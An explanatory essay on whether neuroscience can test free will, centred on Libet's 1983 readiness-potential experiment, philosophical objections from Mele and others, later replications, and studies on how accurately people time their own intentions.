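# Can neuroscience test free will? The experiments, their limits, and the case that freedom is known only from the inside

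## What it would mean to test free will

Free will is the kind of control over their actions that people have in mind when they say a choice was up to them. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what that control is and whether anyone has it. Neuroscientists entered the argument in 1983, when Benjamin Libet and his colleagues reported that the brain activity preceding a movement began before people were aware of deciding to move. Some researchers took this and later findings like it as evidence that free will is an illusion. Others think the experiments measure something other than free will, and a few philosophers hold that no experiment could settle the question.

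In Scientific American's *The Neuroscience of Free Will*, the philosopher Robyn Repko Waller describes deciding to go for an afternoon run when it seems to her that she could have gone for a coffee instead. If an imaginary runner, Ruth, made the same choice with electrodes on her scalp and a camera pointed at her, the experimenter would get a trace of her brain activity and the exact moment she reached for her shoes. Neither recording would show that the choice was up to her. The experimenter would have only Ruth's word for that, and would have to decide how much weight to give it.

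### What Ruth's freedom might consist in

On one view, Ruth chose freely if she ran for her own reasons and nobody forced her. She wanted to clear her head and thought a run would do it, and she would have gone for the coffee if her ankle had been sore. This is one form of compatibilist free will, a kind of control over her actions that she could have even if the past had already settled what she would do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an influential version, in which an action is free if the mental mechanisms that produce it can recognise reasons for and against it and adjust behaviour to them.

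Libertarian free will (unrelated to libertarian politics) is a stronger kind of control, which requires that prior physical causes do not fully fix the choice. It must have been possible for Ruth to pick the coffee even with everything the same up to the moment of choosing, including her mood, her ankle and the state of every neuron. Chance alone would not be enough, since a choice made by a random event in her brain would not be under her control either. Nearly all libertarians also want the choice to respond to reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002). So the libertarian needs most of the evidence that the compatibilist needs, plus evidence of indeterminism at the right point between deliberation and action.

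The two views differ over determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 already settled that Ruth would run this afternoon. Philosophers who think she would then lack free will are called incompatibilists. Pereboom, in *Free Will*, divides them into libertarians, who hold that determinism is false and people have free will, and hard determinists, who hold that determinism is true and people lack free will.

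Determinism is easy to confuse with predictability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes them. On an idealised billiard table with a curved obstacle in the middle, a ball obeys Newton's laws exactly, yet two shots that start out almost alike end up in very different places after several bounces off the obstacle. The laws fix where the ball will be in a minute, but nobody could predict it using an ordinary ruler. Conversely, Ruth's husband may predict her Tuesday runs nearly every time because he knows her, but his success doesn't show whether the universe is deterministic.

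The obvious way to test determinism directly would be to set up the same conditions twice and see whether the same thing happens. Schleim (2026), in *Free will beyond confusion*, objects that a brain with around 86 billion nerve cells, in a constantly changing environment, is never in exactly the same condition twice. An experimenter can still test whether activity in Ruth's brain a second or ten seconds beforehand fixed what she chose. This narrower question is also more relevant to the free will debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary world in which a particle appears without a cause once every thousand years, somewhere in a region a thousand light-years in radius, while everything else follows strict laws. Determinism is false in that world, but that does not help the libertarian.

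Many of the experiments are about conscious control rather than the compatibilist or libertarian hypotheses. Schleim defines control as selecting a goal, keeping to it and carrying it out. Ruth has conscious control of her run if her awareness of what she is doing helps to guide these three stages. She could then, for instance, notice the time at the door and take her shoes off again.

Because these are different hypotheses, the same result can refute one but not another. If physicists established determinism, libertarian free will would be false. But Ruth's run would still have come from her reasons, and her conscious intention could still have been one of its causes, since something can be a cause even if it has causes of its own.

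Suppose instead that recordings showed that her brain had settled on the run before she knew of it, and that her awareness then contributed nothing. She would have lacked conscious control of that run. A libertarian might answer that the unconscious settling was undetermined. Some compatibilists would not be very troubled either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a view on which consciousness brings information together, but the decision itself can form without it. On this view, a delay in awareness is harmless as long as the decision reflects the person's reasons.

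Or suppose that Ruth turns out to have a compulsion to exercise, so strong that she could not choose to stay in. Then she lacks compatibilist free will on this occasion, but whether determinism is true is as open a question as before. Cases like this also refuted an older compatibilist definition, on which a person could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she chosen to. Even the compulsive Ruth meets that definition, because she would have drunk the coffee if she had chosen it, yet she could not choose it.

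### Four questions that people run together

People arguing about free will tend to shift between asking whether choices are determined, whether conscious intentions cause actions, whether people feel free, and whether people are responsible for what they do. Answering one of these questions leaves the others largely open.

The most common mistake is to infer from determinism that intentions have no effect, and psychologists have observed people making it. In work reviewed in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eddy Nahmias and his colleagues described agents whose decisions were completely caused. When they said that thoughts and desires caused the decisions, and that earlier events caused those thoughts and desires, a strong majority of participants called the agents free and responsible. When they said that neural events caused the decisions, fewer than 20% did. Both descriptions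 were equally deterministic. Nahmias attributes the difference to readers taking the neural version to mean that the agent's thoughts made no difference, which determinism does not imply. Critics propose that people instead judge the agent unfree first and then conclude that the thoughts made no difference. On either explanation, people who hear "your brain caused it" are often reacting to something other than determinism.

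Many philosophers define free will as whatever control a person needs in order to deserve praise or blame, but brain recordings cannot show how much control that is, because the question requires an ethical argument. Criminal courts can judge responsibility without settling the metaphysics. Schleim explains that they ask what kind of causes an act had, and in particular whether a disorder had impaired the defendant's insight or control, rather than whether the act had causes at all. He finds that people do the same in daily life. When somebody spills juice on a favourite sweater, the owner wants to know whether it was deliberate, careless or the fault of an uneven floor, and nobody brings up the laws of physics. Experiments on decisions therefore bear on determination and on the causal role of intentions, but they bear on responsibility only when combined with an argument about what people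 deserve.

That leaves the feeling of freedom as evidence. Most people would say that they feel free, but it is harder to establish exactly what they feel. *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono, 2026) reviews two studies with opposite results. Nahmias and colleagues asked 96 undergraduates to think of a tough decision and say what they meant by "I could have chosen otherwise". About two-thirds meant that they could have done so only if something had been different, such as another consideration coming to mind, which is a compatibilist thought. Oisín Deery and colleagues had people choose between two charities, in one condition with real money at stake. They then explained determinism to those who had felt able to choose either, and asked how far they agreed that, if it were true, they could not really have chosen differently. The average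 with real money was 5.78 on a seven-point scale, where seven meant full agreement.

Deery's study at least checked that people had understood determinism, but the lesson may have affected how they remembered the choice, and the check was probably too easy. In a separate study that Honma and colleagues cite, about 95% of participants who had passed a basic comprehension test still agreed with at least one statement that confused determinism with fate, and a similar share agreed with at least one that confused it with the idea that thoughts have no effect. The philosopher Terry Horgan has pointed out that people can also easily misreport what they find by introspection. Ruth may not feel any prior cause pushing her towards the run, but she could easily report this as a feeling that there is no such cause, which is different.

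### Evidence from outside and from inside

Ruth's brain trace and the video of her reaching for her shoes are outside, or third-person, evidence, because anybody with access to the recordings can examine them. Inside, or first-person, evidence is what Ruth knows about her decision because she is the one making it. Philosophers have long relied on inside evidence, and Augustine and the medieval theologian Duns Scotus both appealed to inner experience to defend freedom.

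Ruth's spoken report is partly outside evidence and partly inside evidence. Everybody in the room can hear her say "I decided just then", but only she has access to what the sentence describes. An experimenter who records that time as the time of her decision is trusting that she noticed it correctly, remembered it and put it into the right words. The feeling of freedom has a further weakness as evidence, because it could arise whether or not it is accurate. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* offers a model in which the brain wrongly credits conscious intentions with causing actions. The paper accepts that the model is unnecessary if intentions do cause actions, since people would then feel free because they are free.

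Evidence of either kind can verify a hypothesis by establishing that it is true, falsify it by establishing that it is false, or merely support it by making it more probable. If Ruth picks the coffee on wet days and the run on dry ones, that supports the claim that she responds to reasons. If it emerges that somebody threatened her into running, that falsifies the claim that she ran without coercion. If a brain recording lets an experimenter guess her choice somewhat better than a coin toss would, that supports the claim that earlier brain activity influences her choices, but it falls far short of showing that such activity determines them. Northcott (2018), in *Free will is not a testable hypothesis*, argues that no feasible outside evidence could verify or falsify libertarian free will, but grants that compatibilist free will is often easy to test.

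### What the instruments record

Most of the experiments use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up the small voltages that arise when very large numbers of neurons are active together. EEG tracks changes from one millisecond to the next, but the skull and scalp smear the signal, so it locates the source only to within a few centimetres. The activity that precedes a single movement is usually hard to distinguish from the brain's other activity. Researchers therefore have people repeat the movement dozens of times and average the recordings, which reveals a slow negative drift in voltage before the movement. This drift is called the readiness potential, and much of the debate is about what it is.

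Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or functional MRI, measures changes in blood oxygen. Blood flow increases around active neurons, and the scanner can locate the change to within a few millimetres, even deep in the brain. The increase peaks around five seconds after the neurons fire, so functional MRI is useful for events several seconds apart but poor at ordering events within the same half-second.

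Electrodes implanted in the brain can record the firing of single neurons to the millisecond. But the volunteers are mostly people with epilepsy who have the electrodes implanted so that doctors can find where their seizures start. There are few such volunteers, the doctors choose where the electrodes go, and the electrodes sample only a tiny fraction of the brain's cells.

None of these methods measures a decision directly. As Waller says in Scientific American, researchers have to turn a decision into something measurable before they can study it in an experiment. Since Libet, they have usually done this by asking people when they first became aware of the decision. The typical experiment therefore compares a brain signal of known precision with a report whose precision is disputed.

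### A checklist for the experiments

Each result can be put through the same questions.

1. **What did the researchers measure?** The answer should name a voltage, a blood-oxygen signal, a button press or a reported time, and leave words like "decision" for later. It should also say what sort of action was involved. *Action fluency and conscious intention* lists features that help to make an action voluntary: the agent is conscious of it, it is spontaneous, nothing outside immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. Most neuroscientific studies have concentrated on just one of these. Ruth's run has a reason behind it. Flexing a finger at a random moment in a laboratory is spontaneous and has hardly any reason behind it.

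2. **Which kind of free will does the result bear on?** It may concern the libertarian kind, the compatibilist kind or conscious control, and a result that damages one of them needs a separate argument before it counts against another.

3. **What must one assume to get from the measurement to that kind of free will?** To conclude from an early brain signal that Ruth did not consciously choose her run, one has to assume that the signal was a decision and not mere preparation, that she timed her own awareness correctly, and, if the experiment had her flexing a finger, that choosing to run works the same way.

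## Libet's clock experiment of 1983

### Finding a signal by playing the tape backwards

Libet's experiment relied on the readiness potential (RP), which the neurologist Hans Helmut Kornhuber and his student Lüder Deecke had discovered in Freiburg in 1964. Researchers could already average the brain's responses to flashes or shocks, because they knew when each stimulus would come and could time the recording to match. But they couldn't know in advance when a volunteer would decide to bend a finger. Kornhuber and Deecke (1965), in *Hirnpotentialänderungen bei Willkürbewegungen und passiven Bewegungen des Menschen*, solved this problem by storing the whole recording on magnetic tape with each movement marked, then analysing it backwards from the marks. Deecke, in *Experiments Into Readiness for Action*, calls the method reverse averaging.

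The potential reaches only 10 to 15 millionths of a volt. Averaging many movements reveals it because the brain's other activity is about as likely to be rising as falling at any moment before a movement, so most of it cancels out. What remains shrinks with the square root of the number of movements, so a hundred movements reduce it tenfold. Anything that happens at the same point before every movement keeps its full size.

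Twelve students made 100 to 500 movements in each of 94 experiments, mostly by pressing a key, squeezing a rubber ball or flexing a wrist. On average the slow negative drift began 1 to 1.5 seconds before the muscle became active, though this ranged from 0.4 to 4 seconds between experiments. The drift was larger when the students were concentrating on the task and smaller when they had lost interest, which suggested that it was related to the intention to move.

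The method has two drawbacks, which also apply to Libet's experiment. An average reveals nothing about any single movement. Because the analysis starts from movements, it also cannot show how often the same activity occurs without a movement following.

### One trial

A second is a long time for the brain to be active before a movement that feels spontaneous. Libet wondered whether people are aware of intending to move throughout that second. To find out, he needed a way for them to report when they became aware of the intention, accurate to a fraction of a second.

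Suppose Ruth, the runner, had been one of his volunteers. She leans back in a lounge chair with electrodes on her scalp and right forearm, and looks at the centre of a small round screen about two metres away. A tone tells her to relax and get ready. A few seconds later, a spot of light starts at twelve o'clock and moves clockwise around the edge of the screen. The dial has the sixty divisions of an ordinary clock, but the spot takes only 2.56 seconds to go round, so each "second" on the dial lasts about 43 milliseconds (ms).

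Ruth has to let the spot go round once. After that she can flex her fingers or wrist, quickly and abruptly, whenever she feels like it. The experimenters have asked her to "let the urge to act appear on its own", not to plan when to move, and to notice where the spot is when she first becomes aware of wanting to move.

Say the spot is at 37 when Ruth first notices the wish to move, and at 42 when the electrodes on her forearm pick up the first muscle activity. The spot stops half a second or more later, and Ruth then reports 37. Her W time is when she reports first being aware of the wish to move. Five divisions of the dial come to 213 ms, so on this trial her W time is 213 ms before the movement. The muscle signal also triggers the computer to store the preceding 1.4 seconds of brain activity. After forty trials, the experimenters can average the brain recordings and the W times.

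Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, trained six students to do this. One produced such a weak RP that the researchers could use little of her data, so the results come from the other five. Each attended at least six half-day sessions, usually one a week, and together they completed 37 series of about forty movements in which they reported W. In some sessions the students gave the spot's position as a number, as Ruth did. In others they said only whether the spot had stopped at an earlier or later position than the one they remembered. Both methods gave similar results.

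The students also did two other kinds of series. In one, they made the same movements but reported when they became aware of actually moving. In the other, they kept still and reported when they felt a faint electrical pulse, which the experimenter delivered to the back of the hand at an unpredictable time. The experimenters knew exactly when each pulse occurred, so this series served as a control for errors in using the clock. On average, the students placed the pulse about 50 ms too early.

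### The timings

The students had been told to be spontaneous, but they sometimes admitted to having roughly planned a movement a second or so ahead. Libet's team therefore separated the series that included some preplanning from those in which the students said all forty movements had been spontaneous. The team also listed separately the five spontaneous series that had an unusually late RP. The averages below are in milliseconds before the muscle became active.

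| Series | Number of series | Start of RP | W time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some preplanning | 12 | 1,025 | 233 | about 800 |
| All spontaneous | 20 | 535 | 192 | 343 |
| All spontaneous, late RP | 5 | 270 | 183 | 87 |

The middle row is the famous result. Libet usually rounded it to an RP starting 550 ms before the movement and a W time of 200 ms before it. If the students placed their wish to move 50 ms too early, as they did with the skin pulse, the true W time would be closer to 150 ms before the movement, and the gap between the RP and W would be larger.

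The last row shows how much the size of the gap can depend on where the slow drift is judged to begin. Two researchers judged by eye where the main part of the drift started. They also used a second measure, the point after which 90% of the area under the curve lay, which increased the gap for the five late series from 87 to 334 ms. On either measure, the RP began before the average W time in all 37 series.

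### From the timings to free will

To get from these numbers to the conclusion that nobody has free will, a sceptic needs an argument along these lines:

1. When people moved spontaneously, the RP began before W time.
2. W time is close to the moment when they really became aware of deciding to move.
3. The start of the RP is the brain's decision to move.
4. So the conscious decision did not start the movement. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
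5. Other actions start in the same way as these movements.
6. An action is free only if a conscious decision starts it.
7. So nobody acts freely. (From 4, 5 and 6.)

The experiment supports premise 1, but only for averages. Libet's team could not see the RP on a single trial, so they could not check that it came before the wish to move every time. They compared individual W times with the average RP instead. In 26 of the 36 series they examined, none of the forty or so W times in each series came before the average RP began.

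The evidence for premise 2, that W is accurate, is indirect. The skin-pulse series showed that people can time a sensation fairly well with the clock, but no instrument records when a wish to move enters awareness, so nobody can check W the same way.

The experiment assumes premise 3. Brain activity that regularly comes before a movement could be a decision, or it could be preparation that leaves the decision open. Ruth can fill her water bottle before she has decided to run. Libet and colleagues hedged on this point, writing that the brain "decides" to initiate the act or at least prepares to initiate it. Other researchers have since proposed that the RP largely reflects random fluctuations in brain activity, which trigger a movement when they cross a threshold.

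Premise 5 extends the result from flexing a finger to everything else people do. Mele (2013), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, grants for the sake of argument that Libet's volunteers decided unconsciously, and objects only to this step. The volunteers had no reason to prefer one moment to another, so an automatic process may well have picked the moment for them. When people struggle with temptation or weigh a serious choice, their conscious reasoning may make a conscious decision more likely. An unconscious choice between equally good moments is therefore poor evidence about decisions where people have reason to prefer one option.

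Premise 6 is a philosophical claim that no timing result could establish. A compatibilist who thinks that Ruth acts freely when she responds to her reasons would reject it. Many others would weaken it, requiring a conscious decision to be one of the causes of a free action but not necessarily the first. But then the argument fails, because something that didn't start a process can still help cause its result. Some psychologists have overlooked this. In *Free Will and Science*, Mele quotes Henry Roediger and two colleagues, who thought it clear that an intention cannot cause an action if a correlated neural event comes before the intention. Mele replies that the burning of a firecracker's fuse is one of the causes of the explosion, even though somebody had to light the fuse first.

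The argument also concerns only conscious control. The experiment provides no evidence about whether prior physical causes determine people's choices, so it does not test the indeterminism that libertarians say free will requires.

### What Libet concluded

Libet accepted the argument as far as step 4. The 1983 paper concludes that the brain's initiation of a spontaneous act "can and usually does begin unconsciously", but it leaves room for conscious control in two ways. People might still cancel a movement in the last 150 to 200 ms, after becoming aware of the urge, as the students said they had occasionally done. Libet and his colleagues also said that the evidence did not exclude conscious initiation when people had deliberated beforehand about whether to act or what to do.

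By 1999 Libet was less cautious about extending the result. In *Do We Have Free Will?* he proposed that the same sequence might hold for all voluntary acts, whether or not the person had deliberated. He compared this to measuring the charge on an electron in one isolated system and applying the figure to electrons everywhere. The comparison is weak because physicists have good grounds for thinking all electrons are alike, whereas it is an open question whether picking a moment to flex a wrist is like choosing a career.

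Libet still did not conclude that free will is an illusion, although people cite his experiment as proof that it is. He thought that urges to act "bubble up" unconsciously and that conscious will selects which to carry out and which to veto. He therefore rejected premise 6 and thought free will lies in controlling an action instead of starting it.

### Urges, intentions and decisions

The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks Libet went wrong earlier, by treating several mental states as one. Libet's team asked the students to report when they became aware of "wanting" to move, but also described the experience to them as an urge, an intention or a decision. The students mostly settled on "wanting" or "urge".

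Mele distinguishes between urges, intentions and decisions. Ruth can have an urge to get a coffee while intending to go for a run, because an urge inclines her towards an action, whereas intending to do something means being settled, at least for now, on doing it. A decision is the momentary act of forming an intention, but people have many intentions without deciding on them. Mele's example is a man who unlocks his office door every morning. He intends to unlock it, but he had nothing to decide because he was never in doubt.

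If the states differ, there is an alternative to premise 3. The early part of the RP might belong to a process that produces an urge, and the person might form the intention to move only after noticing that urge. An urge that arises unconsciously does not threaten free will, since hardly anybody believes that they choose their urges. The students who felt an urge and held back show that an urge did not always determine what they did.

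Mele backs this up with an argument from reaction times. In a study by Patrick Haggard and Elena Magno, people watched a Libet clock and pressed a button as fast as they could when they heard a signal. Their muscles became active an average of 231 ms after the signal. Hearing the signal takes up part of that time, so the intention to press must have taken less than 231 ms to activate the muscles. If intentions work at the same speed in Libet's task, 550 ms before the movement is far too early for the intention to have formed, while a time around W fits well.

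A critic could reply that the people in the reaction-time study formed no new intention when the signal came, because they already had a standing intention to press whenever they heard it, and the sound triggered the press. Mele responds that the same could then be true of Libet's volunteers, who began each trial with a standing intention to flex when they noticed an urge.

Another objection is that the volunteers had consciously decided to move before the trial began. Mele distinguishes proximal intentions, to act now, from distal intentions, to act later. Before the spot started moving, Ruth had agreed to take part and intended to flex her wrist sometime in the next few seconds. *The performance of mind* (Cheron and Cebolla, 2026) argues that the conscious intention to move was therefore in place before the RP began, and that only awareness of the exact timing came late.

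Mele's experience as a volunteer in a Libet-style experiment shows how much such a plan can affect what a participant does. He intended to wait for an urge to flex and then act on it, but no urges came. He changed his plan and said "now!" silently to himself, flexed straight away, and reported where the spot had been when he said it. He did not know what caused him to say "now!" at one moment rather than another. But he could be unaware of what caused a decision and still be aware of the decision, and he sees no reason to think that he made his decisions unconsciously.

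Libet's best reply is that planning to move at some point is different from starting to move. A person can deliberate all day and never act, so something else has to turn the plan into action at a particular moment. In the series with some preplanning, the students had thought about roughly when to move, but they still reported the wish to move *now* about 200 ms before the movement, and the RP still began well before that wish. So the final step did not begin consciously even when the students had consciously planned ahead.

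Libet also argued against the idea that the conscious urge triggers the act. People carry out habitual actions with no conscious wish that they can report, so a voluntary act can go ahead without a conscious trigger. Similarly, three of the five students in his experiment said that a few of their movements had taken them by surprise, with no urge beforehand.

The reply about planning refutes the view that the earlier decision fixed the moment of movement. But it also reduces what the unconscious process can have settled. Ruth had consciously decided that she would flex, which hand she would use and roughly when. Only the exact moment within a few seconds was left open, and the experimenters had asked her to leave that to an urge that came on its own, so it's hardly surprising that something she was not aware of produced the urge.

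The reply about triggers is weaker. A conscious urge may still trigger a movement when it is present, even if other movements happen without one, just as alarms wake some people even though others wake without them. Mele suggests that some volunteers may have treated the urge as a signal to move, and others as a signal to decide whether to move. The timings fit both possibilities, as well as Libet's view that the urge triggered nothing.

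One of Mele's objections can be tested directly. Libet's computer stored brain activity only when a muscle moved, so nobody knows how often the first 300 ms of an RP occurred in his volunteers without a movement following. If this happened often, the start of an RP could not be a decision to move. Discover's *The Ghost of Libet Returns* describes a later search by Travers and colleagues through continuous brain recordings, which found no convincing RP-like events except just before voluntary actions. That counts against the idea that RPs frequently occur without a movement. It doesn't show that the RP is a decision, since a process that produces urges might also be active only when a movement is close.

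### Repeating the experiment

People argued about these results for almost forty years before Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021) combined the evidence in *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*. They screened 1,621 articles and found 43 studies, with 804 participants in total, in which people chose when to move and reported when they intended to move or when they became aware of moving.

Only six of those studies, with 53 participants in total, provided the gap between the start of the brain activity and W time. The average gap was 479 ms, somewhat larger than Libet's. Its 95% confidence interval, which indicates how precisely the studies estimate the average, was 344 to 614 ms. The studies differed from one another by more than chance would explain, so the true gap in a further study of this kind would probably fall within a wider range, from 116 to 842 ms.

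Even at the bottom of that range, the brain activity starts first, so the order of events looks fairly secure, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Six other studies recorded brain activity alongside people's reports, but their published results didn't include when the activity began. Braun and colleagues asked for these times and received none. One statistical check suggested that small studies with smaller gaps might have gone unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the average to 422 ms. Two other checks showed no sign of this, although such checks are not very sensitive with only six studies in the analysis.

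Part of the disagreement between studies probably comes from measuring different things. Some used the ordinary RP and others the lateralised readiness potential, which is the difference between the two sides of the brain and indicates which hand is about to move. Researchers also used different criteria for when the activity started. The choice of signal can even change whether the brain activity or the conscious intention comes first. In a 2002 experiment by Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller, which Braun and colleagues describe, the conscious intention came before the lateralised potential. If the hand-specific part of the signal comes after the intention, it is harder to insist that the brain had already decided on that particular movement, though a defender of Libet can still say that general preparation had begun.

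There is much more evidence about W alone. Across 33 studies, people reported their intention an average of 122 ms before the movement, compared with Libet's 200 ms. Individual studies vary a great deal. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023), a review that Mele co-wrote, cites averages ranging from 74 ms before the movement in one experiment to about 355 ms in another. Later studies have not supported one of Libet's odder findings, that his students reported moving 86 ms before their muscles became active. Across those studies, people placed the movement about 13 ms after it began.

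Braun and colleagues found only one attempt to repeat the whole original experiment, which Tomáš Dominik and colleagues published in 2018. According to Triggiani and colleagues, Dominik's participants reported W about 105 ms later than Libet's had, and the skin pulse 193 ms later. Dominik's team suspected that training explained the difference. Libet's students had practised on skin pulses and been told the correct times, and the new participants had not.

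The meta-analysis also bears on Mele's distinction between urges and intentions. When researchers asked people to report an urge, the average W time was 160 ms before the movement, and when they asked for an intention, it was 98 ms. This order fits the idea that an urge comes before an intention, but the difference was not statistically significant. The time between W and the reported moment of moving did differ significantly, at 153 ms for urges and 124 ms for intentions. These results suggest that W time depends partly on the word the experimenter uses, but they cannot show that the volunteers were timing two separate mental events, because they come from different studies that also differed in other ways.

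## Whether people can time their own intentions

Ruth's report put W at 213 ms before the movement, but it does not show what happened at that moment. Her intention to flex may have begun then, or it may have begun earlier and she only noticed it then. Or perhaps nothing in particular happened then, and Ruth worked out afterwards where the spot must have been, assuming that people decide shortly before they act. If W is a guess of this kind, the gap between the RP and W does not measure a delay in awareness.

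### From a feeling to a place on the dial

Libet and colleagues told the students to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen and not to follow the spot. Ruth has to watch for a wish to move while tracking the spot out of the corner of her eye, match the wish to the spot's position, and remember that position until the trial ends. The illuminated lines on the dial are 107 ms apart, so Libet's average W time of about 200 ms is less than two of those gaps.

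Psychologists knew long before Libet that people make systematic mistakes with clocks like this. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, used one in the nineteenth century to study when people perceive sounds and other stimuli. *Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) reviews the research since then. People tend to remember a moving pointer as further along than it was. In one early experiment, participants placed events too early when the pointer moved slowly and too late when it moved fast, and practice made their answers later instead of more precise. People also differ over which part of an event they count as its moment, since even a key press lasts more than 200 ms. They could differ even more over an intention that builds up gradually.

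Libet's skin-pulse series can correct for errors like these only if people misjudge the time of a wish to move by the same amount as they misjudge the time of a pulse. In experiments described in The Psychologist, Danquah and his colleagues found that the error changed with the sense they tested and with the speed of the clock. They concluded that it is very hard to know what correction, if any, to apply to a decision. They added that errors of the size they found would mean Libet had underestimated how long the brain activity preceded the intention.

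### Changing the report after the movement

Nothing that happens after Ruth flexes her wrist can change the time at which she noticed the wish to flex it. So if a later event changes the time she reports, she must be basing her report on more than the noticing.

Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2007), in *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution*, tested this with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a coil held against the head to briefly disturb the brain tissue beneath it with a magnetic pulse. After people made a simple spontaneous movement, the researchers aimed a pulse at the presupplementary motor area, a region near the top of the frontal lobes that helps prepare voluntary movements. The pulse made people report an earlier time for their intention and a later time for their movement. It had about the same effect whether it came immediately after the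 movement or 200 ms later, and control experiments indicated that the effect depended on where the researchers aimed the pulse. If the pulse had only blurred people's memory of the clock, it would not obviously have shifted the two reports in opposite directions. Lau's team concluded that the perceived time of an intention depends partly on brain activity after the action.

Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, changed what people heard and saw when they moved. In their first experiment, a beep followed each movement by 5 to 60 ms, to make people think they had moved slightly later than they had. The later the beep came, the later people said they had decided. At every delay except the shortest, they placed the decision after their muscles had begun the movement. In the second experiment, people watched their own hand on video. When Banks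 and Isham delayed the picture by 120 ms, people reported deciding 44 ms later.

*Learning to infer the time of our actions and decisions*, a larger experiment by Matute, Cubillas and Garaizar, shows how far such reports can shift. Students pressed a space bar while watching a Libet clock. A tone followed the press either at once or after half a second, except in a final set of trials, which had no tone. One group reported when they had pressed the bar, and another when they had decided to press it. The averages below show the reported times relative to the actual press.

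| What people reported | No tone | Tone at once | Tone after 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they pressed (56 people) | 8 ms before | 11 ms before | 81 ms after |
| When they decided (49 people) | 24 ms before | 11 ms before | 28 ms after |

With the late tone, people on average reported deciding after the action that the decision was supposed to have caused. Matute's team concluded that people infer when they decided from the consequences of their actions.

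The figures better support a weaker conclusion. Delaying the tone by 500 ms moved the reported decision by only 39 ms, so people cannot simply have been subtracting a fixed time from the tone. The reported press moved further, by 92 ms, but nobody would conclude that people had no experience of pressing the space bar, since they can feel a finger hitting it. They may have had a real but imprecise memory of when they pressed it, and adjusted that memory using the tone. The same could be true of their decisions.

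Moving may shift the reported time of an intention towards the time of the movement, but testing this requires an intention with no movement after it. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, achieved this with a 27-year-old man who could not move his hands because of a spinal injury. He had 96 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. When he intended to close his hand, a computer recognised the pattern of activity and stimulated his forearm muscles, making the hand squeeze a ball. A tone followed 300 ms later. He watched a Libet clock and reported when he had intended to move, when he had moved or when he had heard the tone.

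In some trials the researchers switched off the stimulation, so that he intended to squeeze but his hand stayed still. He judged that his intention came about 200 ms earlier in these trials than in those where his hand moved, at 796 ms rather than 597 ms before the movement began or would have begun. That shift is as large as Libet's average W time. The result comes from one man who had been moving his hand through a computer for years, so nobody knows whether other people's reports would shift as much.

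If movements generally make people report their intentions as later than they were in this way, people become aware of their intentions earlier than W suggests, and the gap between the RP and awareness is smaller than Libet thought. The errors Danquah found suggest a larger gap instead.

A study of numbed hands seems at first to count against the idea that people infer their intentions from what happens afterward. In *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, Shum, Galang and Brass (2025) had 78 people put a hand and forearm in water for 20 seconds before doing a block of 20 clock trials with the right hand. The water was at 10°C, or comfortably warm in a comparison condition. The average W time was 76 ms before the key press after chilling the right hand, 67 ms after chilling the left, and 77 ms after warming the right. The researchers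 calculated that the data were about 17 times as probable if the three conditions made no difference to W as if they did.

But Shum's team designed the study to answer a different question, whether signals from the hand help trigger a spontaneous movement. They chilled the hand before the movement but did not delay its feedback, and a person with a cold finger can still feel and hear a key go down at the right time. The participants rated their pain but not how numb the hand was while they pressed, and the researchers suspect the cooling may not have altered sensation enough. The result suggests that W does not depend heavily on how sharply people feel the movement. It does not contradict Banks and Isham, who changed *when* the movement seemed to happen.

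### Practice, instructions and the clock

Reports also change with practice. In Matute's experiment, the students' reported decision times became earlier over the trials, though nobody told them how accurate they were. When the tone came late, they first placed their decisions well after the press, but by the last ten trials of that kind they placed them at about the same time as the press. When the tone came at once, they first placed the decision at the press and later placed it before the press. Stopping after ten trials instead of forty would have produced different W times for the same people.

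Practice also affects how people time their intentions. Shum and colleagues had participants practise timing the key press before timing the intention, because studies by Dominik and colleagues and by Sanford and colleagues had shown that people separate the two times better after practising in this order. The practice may teach people to tell two experiences apart, but it could also hint at the expected answer. Someone who has just reported when she moved, and is then asked when she decided to move, can guess that the second time should be earlier. Better separation between the two reports does not show which explanation is right. Libet's participants had also timed both the movement and the intention, in separate series over many sessions, so his results are open to the same doubt.

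Watching a clock may also alter the brain activity that researchers compare with W. In 2011 Jeff Miller, Peter Shepherdson and Judy Trevena found that average EEG activity before a key press differed substantially depending on whether people had to monitor a clock. Some of what looks like preparation for a movement in Libet-style experiments could therefore come from watching the clock. Not all of it can, because Kornhuber and Deecke discovered the RP in people who had no clock to watch.

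### Interrupting people before they move

Many of these problems arise because people report an intention after acting on it. In 2008 Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett introduced a method that interrupts people before they act. *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2016) describes a version in which Ruth would look at landscape photographs and press a button with either thumb whenever she felt like seeing the next one. At a random moment she would hear a beep. If she was already intending to press, she would have to cancel the press. Otherwise she would ignore the beep.

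Suppose Ruth would press ten seconds into a trial if there were no beep. If the beep comes at seven seconds, she has no intention yet, so she ignores it and presses three seconds later. If it comes at nine seconds and she is already intending to press, she cancels, and no press is recorded. If it comes just before ten seconds, she can't stop her thumb in time. After many trials, the experimenters take the recorded presses and measure how long before each one the beep came. They find many beeps several seconds before a press, but few in the period when Ruth was aware of her intention and could still cancel it. The point where beeps become scarce gives an estimate of when her awareness began, without requiring her to read a clock.

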